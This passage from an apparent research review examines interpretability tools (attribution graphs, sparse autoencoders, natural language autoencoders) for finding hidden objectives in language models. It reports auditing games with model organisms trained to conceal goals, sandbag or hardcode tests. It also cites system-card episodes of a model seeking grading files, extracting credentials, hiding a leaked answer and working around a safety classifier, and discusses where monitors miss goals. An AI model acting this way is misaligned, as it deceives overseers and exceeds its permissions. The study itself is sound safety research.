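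Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a better check, because earlier researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a suitable later year. Certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Some of the roughly 590,000 features in Goodfire's CLT fired on larger numbers and were clearly related to the task. But the most influential one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another had an effect only when the starting year ended in 06 to 14. Goodfire measured each feature in isolation, which may explain some of the difference from the known mechanism.

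The soup example has a similar uncertainty. The direct path from recipe features to chocolate could be a hardwired habit, as Lindsey and colleagues believe, or the CLT could have skipped an intermediate step that involved the goal. The change to "vegetables" confirms that the bias features mattered but doesn't show how strong the direct path was. A second graph built with per-layer transcoders would be a useful check.

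### Attention and suppressed features

Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple, but then the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Haiku correctly chose B. The graph showed that information about the letter B reached the answer, but not how the model had picked B over the other options. They say this omission makes some graphs "essentially useless".

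The part of the computation that the method freezes could be the part that matters most for finding hidden objectives. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer instead of calculating the cosine, but not why it used the suggestion. If the reason was a tendency to please the user, it was probably in the frozen part.

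Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which depends on the activation at the position looking for information and the activation at the position that might supply it. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

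score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · W u_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and b_j are the strengths of features at the two positions, u_i and u_j are their directions, and W is one of the head's matrices. For example, an "answer needed" feature of strength 2 and a "correct answer" feature of strength 3 would add 3 to the score if the weight between their directions were 0.5.

In the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that attended to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945. When they changed where that feature was active, Haiku chose a different option. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs from earlier tokens.

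Their method also has drawbacks. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. The researchers also had to use SAEs at every layer instead of a CLT, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With SAEs, the effects of features through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret.

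Models can also compensate for changes in attention. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of Haiku's attention heads to change its answer. They think they needed that many because other heads take over when the usual ones stop attending. When they froze the heads they weren't changing, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. An auditor who suppressed a goal's effect on only a few heads might therefore wrongly conclude that the goal didn't matter.

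Work on attention has continued in 2026. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a tracing method that aims to explain why each head attends where it does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of directions that produce high attention scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic released for studying heads. But the most accessible software still freezes attention patterns rather than explaining them. It is an open-source library by Draye and colleagues, who list attention as an important next addition.

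Standard graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, a feature for being unable to answer is active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress it. A graph of a confident answer would not show the suppressed feature. A hidden goal could work the same way, by switching off a feature that would normally make the model refuse or admit something. Ameisen and colleagues find such features by comparing pairs of prompts where the feature is active in only one, but an auditor can do this only after guessing what might be missing.

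### Larger models and longer answers

Existing results suggest that bigger models make a CLT's task harder. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had three times as many features, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. This comparison covers only two models, and the researchers chose different training settings for them.

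Error nodes are also most common where an auditor might most need an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal after a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request. A secret trigger made of unusual text could be just as hard to trace.

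Feature splitting makes the graphs more complicated as dictionaries grow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. In larger CLTs, each feature was active in fewer of the prompts. A goal whose feature has split could therefore appear as different features in different graphs.

Long prompts also make the full graph harder to compute, because it takes one backward pass through the model for each active feature. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and, if they are spread evenly over the layers, about 5.5 million possible connections. A 1,000-token prompt has 235,000 active features and about 14 billion possible connections. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by starting from the output and tracing only the most influential nodes, but they may then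 miss a goal whose influence comes from many weak connections.

Each graph also explains only one output token. The final answer depends partly on words the model wrote earlier, and explaining why it wrote those words requires further graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced analyst usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph. At that rate, studying a graph for every token of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or about 5 to 10 working years. In the hidden-goal study, the researchers knew to trace the "And" that began the extra rhyme, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which token to choose.

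*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents a way to automate the grouping of features, which takes up much of an analyst's time. Graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B contain about 600 to 5,000 features. For each graph, a language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes a few new prompts about them. Software then groups the features by how they respond to these prompts.

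Birardi and Paulo tested the groups on questions about state capitals by suppressing the features for one state and strengthening those for Texas. This changed the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for manually made groups and none for random features matched by number and layer. When they extended the test to other pairs of states and other subjects, the success rate ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters of famous pictures.

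This method could save auditors a lot of time on behaviour they already partly understand. But it takes its concepts from the prompt and the answer. For the soup question, it would presumably generate prompts about soup, ingredients and chocolate, and none about reward models. An auditor would have to suspect the hidden goal already to add it to the list of concepts.

The largest models traced so far appear to be Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company used attribution graphs to investigate the model's behaviour before release. Anthropic hasn't published parameter counts for Opus 4.6 or 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers have mostly worked with much smaller models, such as Gemma 2 2B, which has a public CLT with about 2.5 million features.

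The 70-billion-parameter Llama organisms would be a natural next test because researchers know their implanted goals, but training a CLT for them could cost a million dollars in computing. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build the same kind of graph from per-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons. These graphs would be harder to read and would probably explain less of the model's computation, but they could show whether researchers can still trace the path from goal to answer in a model that large.

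## Auditing games: which model sizes were tested and whether the tools helped

Auditing games are a harder test of a tool than studies in which the researchers already know the implanted goal. The table lists the main exercises from 2025 and 2026 that are relevant to SAEs and related tools. A dash marks missing information.

| Exercise | Model and size | Implanting method | Dictionary | Result without it | Result with it |
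|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | Documents about the goal, then training on answers | SAE trained partly on those documents | The one team limited to chat failed | All three teams succeeded, but they also had the training data |
| Auditing agent, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | Same model organism | SAE trained partly on those documents | – | 13% alone, 42% with many runs pooled |
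| Auditing agent, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | Variant of the same organism | SAE trained on generic text | Under 3% | Under 3%, against 12–15% with a tool that describes activations in words |
| Llama replication, 2025 | Llama 3.3, 70B | Documents, then preference training | Goodfire SAE | No game | No game |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Llama 3.3, 70B | Documents or example conversations | Goodfire SAE | 35.5% | Little benefit |
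| AuditBench, 2026 | Qwen 3, 14B | Documents or example conversations | None | No audits | No audits |
| Sandbagging games, 2025 | – | – | – | Black-box access was not enough | – |

Investigators have therefore used SAEs in scored audits of only two base models, and none of these audits varied a model's size while keeping everything else the same.

### The human game and the first auditing agents

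The first game used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward-model biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed. This result alone is weak evidence that access made the difference, because if one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the chat-only team.

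The game also can't separate the benefit of access to the weights from the benefit of access to the training data. All the successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. Their methods included using SAE features that were highly active on those documents and aggressively questioning the model until it revealed secret information.

Human auditing games produce few data points because expert auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic replaced the human teams with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning and inspect its SAE features. This agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings,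 which raised the success rate to 42%.

Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The researchers pooled many more than four runs, so either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the agent combining them often didn't recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have the same difficulty, without a known answer to check against.

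The researchers tested their agent on the same game they had used to develop it, which may have inflated its score. They found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own data but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. The paper suggests that the SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents.

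### Repeating the experiment at 70 billion parameters

The Llama 3.3 70B replication gave outsiders a similar organism to study, since they can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku. The original had learned to exploit the biases through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers under instructions that brought out the biases to different degrees. A classifier counted how many biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

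Unlike the DPO version, the version trained to imitate high-scoring answers didn't extend its behaviour to the biases held out of training. The final stage, which taught the model not to confess, also used DPO.

Two tricks for revealing the original model organism's biases worked less well on the replication. Having the original write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves oddly for some unknown reason revealed them in 11.4%. On the replication, both rates were close to zero in 100 attempts each.

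The two model organisms differ in family and training as well as, presumably, size, so comparing them doesn't show that larger models conceal goals better. The researchers also didn't run an auditing game on the replication, so they didn't test whether the SAE feature they found in it helps auditors.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the best evidence about SAEs at 70 billion parameters because it covers many goals instead of one. Its 14 behaviours range from flattering every user to favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it infers that it is generating training data.

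Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training models on either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. In their March 2026 summary, models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of attempts, and those trained on documents in about 51%.

To reduce these rates, the researchers trained some models to imitate rewritten answers that revealed nothing. They trained others with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also made the original confessions less likely. KTO worked better and produced the organisms that were hardest to audit.

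The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. It could always chat with the target and choose the system prompt, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. In each setting, the researchers ran it 16 times on each of the 56 organisms, for a total of 896 runs.

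| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
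| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them on the target and gave the investigator all the results. The same techniques were almost useless when the investigator had to write its own prompts, partly because it often didn't use the techniques at all. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a tool for making the target continue plain text, it never used that tool.

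SAEs gave little benefit on any type of organism. White-box tools as a group helped with one type, as the next table shows. The table averages results across five tools: SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that reads token predictions from a middle layer, and a model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Implanting method | Training against confession | Change in success with white-box tools |
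|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | about 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

A tool can lower the success rate by taking up the investigator's attention. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

### Where the SAE helped and where it failed

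The SAE's clearest success was with a model organism that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. In the version trained first on documents and then by imitation, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs without the SAE and eight of 16 with it. The investigator saw SAE features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

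If the SAE had no effect, the chance of such a large improvement would be a little under 1%. With 56 organisms to choose from, however, one such result by chance wouldn't be very surprising. The transcripts make the SAE's role more believable than the count alone does, but two of the black-box tools with generated prompts did better even here, each finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The SAE also produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One organism responds to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers and presenting this as a complete solution. The SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding.

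The SAE tool's design may explain some of the poor results. It always returned features from the same 50 generic prompts, and the investigator couldn't apply it to a conversation of its own, so the tool could easily miss a goal that depends on context. No white-box tool helped with the organism that favours Anthropic researchers, probably because the generic prompts didn't activate its goal. Having the target write user messages with generated prompts worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the goal was implanted, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

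A stronger investigator might have seen what the programming feature implied. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so 35.5% is not a good estimate of what an audit could now achieve. The value of the SAE is harder to predict, because a better investigator would interpret features more cleverly but would also write better prompts, so it might need the features less.

### The 14-billion-parameter versions and sandbagging

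Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the same 14 behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, using the same data and methods. Like the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, these models showed their behaviours and rarely confessed to them, so the training methods work at both sizes. But the researchers ran the investigator only on the Llama models, so AuditBench doesn't show whether the smaller models are easier to audit. Even if someone audited both sets, any difference could come from the model family instead of the size.

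Black-box tools may do worse when a model's goal is to hide an ability. Sandbagging models deliberately underperform on capability tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify these models in the auditing games that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. A well-chosen prompt can bring out flattery, but a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model is unable to solve the problem or is failing on purpose.

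### Describing activations in words

With an activation verbalizer, researchers insert an activation into a language model where a word's vector would normally go, and the model writes a description of the activation. This method doesn't use the list of features.

One kind, an activation oracle, answers questions such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, so it has to generalise from those to hidden goals. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the two best white-box tools. They found the anti-regulation behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, compared with eight for the SAE. But an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, which is a problem if the auditor asks whether the model is hiding something.

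A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a second network, the activation reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both learn to reduce the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to smaller errors.

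This objective doesn't require the text to make sense. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance at the start and 60 to 80% at the end.

The verbalizer uses English in place of the SAE's dictionary, so a rare goal doesn't need its own feature. It can combine ordinary words to describe something that was rare in its training. It also starts with all of the studied model's knowledge, including knowledge of the documents used to implant a goal.

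### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA and an SAE on a variant of the original Haiku organism. They trained both at the same layer on generic text, without the synthetic documents, and gave them to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it hadn't learned about the published game. This precaution will be harder to take with newer models.

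Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the organism's training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with the NLA. Without the NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and read that this was an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, which exposed the habit but not the reason for it.

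This is the best result so far for a white-box tool on a concealed goal when the auditor has no training data to search, but at least 85% of audits still failed. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and barely increased the number of behaviours it found. When the agent could search the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

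The result depended heavily on the choice of layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers used that depth for their general tests on three Claude models, so without the earlier discovery they might well have used it here too and missed the connection to reward models.

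An NLA also takes a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. The trained verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

Some evidence suggests that an auditor can reuse a verbalizer after a model is fine-tuned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers for four base models to 12 copies fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions included the word at 14 to 27% of positions. However, these models hint at the word openly, so a verbalizer might sometimes guess it from the surrounding text, and a goal that leaves no hints would be a harder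 test.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared NLAs with a released activation oracle that received only a generic request. Language models acting as monitors had to pick the true account of an activation from the description alone. They did somewhat worse with the oracle's descriptions than with the NLA's. The two descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts, so an auditor could learn something from using both.

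### Whether a description is true

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. They may quote a sentence that isn't in the conversation, or name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. An auditor can check those claims against the text, but not claims about the model's reasons.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is part of the method. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text is true. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may work from the list of words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without changing the score.

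In an earlier related test, the NLA's developers deleted single claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all those claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about statements of purpose. They also point out that false claims didn't become rarer during training, though they should have if accuracy improved the reconstruction enough.

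Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them throughout. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and what period a text came from, although the reconstructions kept improving.

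Some of the faults can be reduced. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions, and briefly rewarded it for true claims at the end of training. Its descriptions became substantially more accurate and most of the test scores improved, but not the score on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. That test is closer to an audit for hidden objectives than most of the others because it concerns the model's reasons, and the activations may not contain information about those reasons at all.

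The criticism doesn't invalidate the auditing result, because the graders checked the agent's reports against the goal the researchers had implanted. Šekrst and Geld note that outside a game there is no known goal to check against. An auditor can still test what a description suggests by steering the model or searching its training data. But the game's only target had a hidden goal, so the game couldn't measure how often an NLA would lead an agent to report a hidden goal in a model that has none. A blind game that Anthropic ran in 2026 was better suited to measuring this because it included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage work.

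### How closely model organisms resemble real models

All these scores depend on how the researchers implanted the goals. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves traces that make a model organism unusually easy to read. They ran 33 organisms and their original models on random web text unrelated to the implanted behaviour, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they converted this difference into words, or added it to the model's activations while it generated text, the results resembled the fine-tuning data.

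An agent based on GPT-5 could see these results and send the models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no access to activations. The subject probably shows up in the activations because of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time.

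Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of this advantage, although some models then learned the implanted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces, so a goal acquired during such training would probably be much harder to find with this method. The same effect may explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped most with organisms trained on documents. All of those documents were about the implanted behaviour, while half the example conversations were generic.

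Fine-tuning can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested the logit lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model directly into likely next words, on 19 organisms built on OLMo 2 1B. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test and 0.61 with the quality of their chat. Researchers who test a tool on badly damaged organisms could therefore reject it even though it would work on an undamaged model.

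The two studies give partly conflicting advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang, Bau and Wallace found that adding chat data could make an organism's conversation and reasoning less natural. They prefer to train with DPO and then average the organism's weights with the original model's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

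A smaller q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the implanted behaviour.

Mistakes in training data can have large effects too. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The worst affected organism invented a user's reply in 66% of its responses on a targeted test. An auditor who noticed this could have spent a long time investigating a behavior that nobody meant to implant. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

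### An experiment that would isolate size

Minder and colleagues came closest to comparing sizes, by implanting the same false facts in Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. In their statistical analysis, the choice of model made little clear difference to how well the agent did. But the models weren't concealing the facts, and the method compared activations before and after fine-tuning without using a dictionary.

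Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA explained the smallest share of variance but did best on four of five tests. They warn against attributing these results to scale, since the amount of training also differed between the models.

To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need a family of models that share an architecture and training recipe. Google's Gemma 3 is a reasonable choice because Gemma Scope 2 already provides SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters. They would implant the same goals at every size, using varied training data, and adjust the training until the models showed their goals equally often and confessed equally rarely. This adjustment is needed because a small model given the same number of training steps as a large one might learn the goal less well or lose more of its other abilities.

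The investigator, its budget and its instructions would stay the same. Some runs would include the SAE, some would include an SAE with random features, and some would have neither. For a model of size N, the benefit of the tool is then

benefit(N) = success rate with the SAE − success rate without it

The benefit from the tools is more informative than the success rate alone, since larger models might be harder or easier to question. The SAE with random features would show whether any improvement came from real features or from suggestive labels. Each size would also need model organisms without a hidden goal, so that the researchers could count false positives.

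The researchers would have to run the experiment with two kinds of dictionary. In one version, every model's dictionary would have the same number of features. In the other, the dictionary would grow until the reconstruction error was the same at every model size. If the benefit shrank with model size only in the first version, a larger dictionary would solve the problem. If it shrank in both, there would be another cause, perhaps the depth at which larger models represent their goals, so the researchers should test several layers in each model.

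An experiment the size of AuditBench could detect only fairly large differences between model sizes in how much the tools help. With 56 organisms at each size, 16 runs per setting and success rates near 35%, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 6 percentage points. With 14 organisms, it would be about 12 points. Both figures hold only if all runs are independent, but runs on the same organism tend to succeed or fail together, so adding new goals would improve the experiment more than repeating the old ones.

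## Use on the largest production models

Companies also use these methods on their strongest models, where nobody has planted a goal, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. The most detailed public account is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on safety and capability tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

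### The dictionary for Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training. This may not be the best depth for finding goals, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for the Haiku organism missed the connection to reward models at about the same depth. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of Mythos Preview.

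The card's text doesn't give the size of the dictionary, but its figures label features by number. *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the card, lists seven of these numbers, and the highest is 2,527,250. If the numbering is consecutive, the dictionary has at least 2.5 million features. If the seven were a random draw, the best estimate of its size would be

2,527,250 × (1 + 1/7) ≈ 2.9 million

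If the features were drawn at random, a dictionary of more than 3.9 million would give a highest feature number this low less than 5% of the time. Anthropic chose these features for their meaning, so they may not behave like a random draw. Even so, the dictionary is probably much smaller than the 34-million-feature one that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet two years earlier.

By the frequency rule, 2.5 million live features would cover concepts that appear at least once in about 2.5 million tokens. That might be enough to cover the invented goal that was active on one token in a million, but not the one with a secret trigger, which was active on one token in a billion.

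### Monitoring transcripts during training

Anthropic used the SAE to look for problems in the model during training. It began with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to find matching features. They later added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts.

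The researchers then sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged any transcript where this value was above the 99th percentile for a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

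Anthropic had never done this at such a scale. It fixed some of the training problems it found, but never used the features' activations directly as a training signal. Training a model to keep a "deception" feature inactive could teach it to deceive in a way the feature doesn't detect.

Filtering the flagged transcripts matters as much as flagging them. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, so with 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because each feature has more chances to exceed its threshold. If a feature had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its threshold on each ordinary token, it would flag about 1% of 10,000-token transcripts and almost 10% of 100,000-token transcripts.

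The pipeline could miss a hidden objective for two reasons. The objective might not be on the list, as is probably true of a secret loyalty to a particular country. It might also be active all the time, like the goal in the Haiku organism. If the calibration transcripts came from a model that already had such a goal, the goal's feature would be strong in those transcripts too, which would raise the threshold. The pipeline is better suited to catching occasional departures from a model's normal behaviour.

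### What the flagged transcripts contained

In one episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found files with the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another episode, the model was doing a task in a web browser and decided that its tools were inadequate. It used the computer's application finder to run commands directly, while features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.

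A reader of either transcript could have noticed the problem from the model's commands alone. The features were mainly useful for finding these transcripts among many others.

In a third episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature labelled as guilt over moral wrongdoing fired as the model considered it, which wasn't apparent from the text. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes would teach the model to ignore restrictions it recognised, and that this habit could spread to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. The feature's label doesn't show that the model felt guilty, or even that it judged the action to be wrong.

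The order in which features activate can also help investigators reconstruct an incident. In one case, a database held the answer that an early version of Mythos Preview had to work out, and the instructions put those entries off limits. The model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information activated only after the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

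The model had discussed the margin of error openly in its reasoning, so this cover-up was visible to anyone reading the whole transcript. Anthropic found only a few cover-ups by earlier versions of the model and none by the final version.

Features can also make an action look more sinister than it was. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, but the activation verbalizer's output indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor who saw only the features might have reported deliberate deception.

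### Turning up a feature can prevent the act

In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model didn't have the necessary credentials. When it explained this, the user replied that it had done this before. The model searched for credentials in several places, then tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was most active when the model proposed reading that memory.

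Strengthening the feature made the model stop, say the task was unsafe and refuse, whereas it should have led to more searching if the feature promoted this behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, the rate at which the model kept searching fell from about 90% to nearly zero, while refusals rose to 100%. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model no longer considered looking in memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means.

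In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature made a bad action more common, but strengthening it further made the action rarer. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and its bad connotations, so that a weak push makes the action more salient and a strong one triggers refusal. The researchers had also derived emotion vectors from stories about characters feeling each emotion. The ten nearest to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions such as disgust and rage, which fits Anthropic's explanation. But the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so the emotional part can't account for much of the feature's direction.

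This is a problem for auditors who use steering to narrow down a list of suspicious features. Wang and colleagues did this starting with one fixed strength, so they would have dropped a feature that caused refusals at that strength, even if it encouraged the bad action at a lower one. Testing several strengths in both directions and recording why the model stopped would help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports some progress towards a shortcut. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

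The researchers also looked for causes of a broader group of destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete or overwriting another developer's work. They cut off real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. They tested a large panel of SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors, and found three groups with reliable effects, all consisting of emotion or persona vectors.

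Steering with vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model less likely to stop and think, and more likely to take destructive actions. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for cautious or perfectionist characters. *Section 4b* reports about 4% more destructive actions for the positive emotions and 5 to 6% fewer for the other two groups. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active than usual before destructive actions. An auditor searching feature labels for words like "harm" would probably not have suspected these vectors.

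### Tracing behaviour back to training

To find out which of these behaviours came from post-training, Anthropic cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action and had both the pretrained model and the final one continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, by about 35 and 25 percentage points respectively, according to *Section 4b*. Destructive actions were 13 points less common in the final model, and deception was modestly less common.

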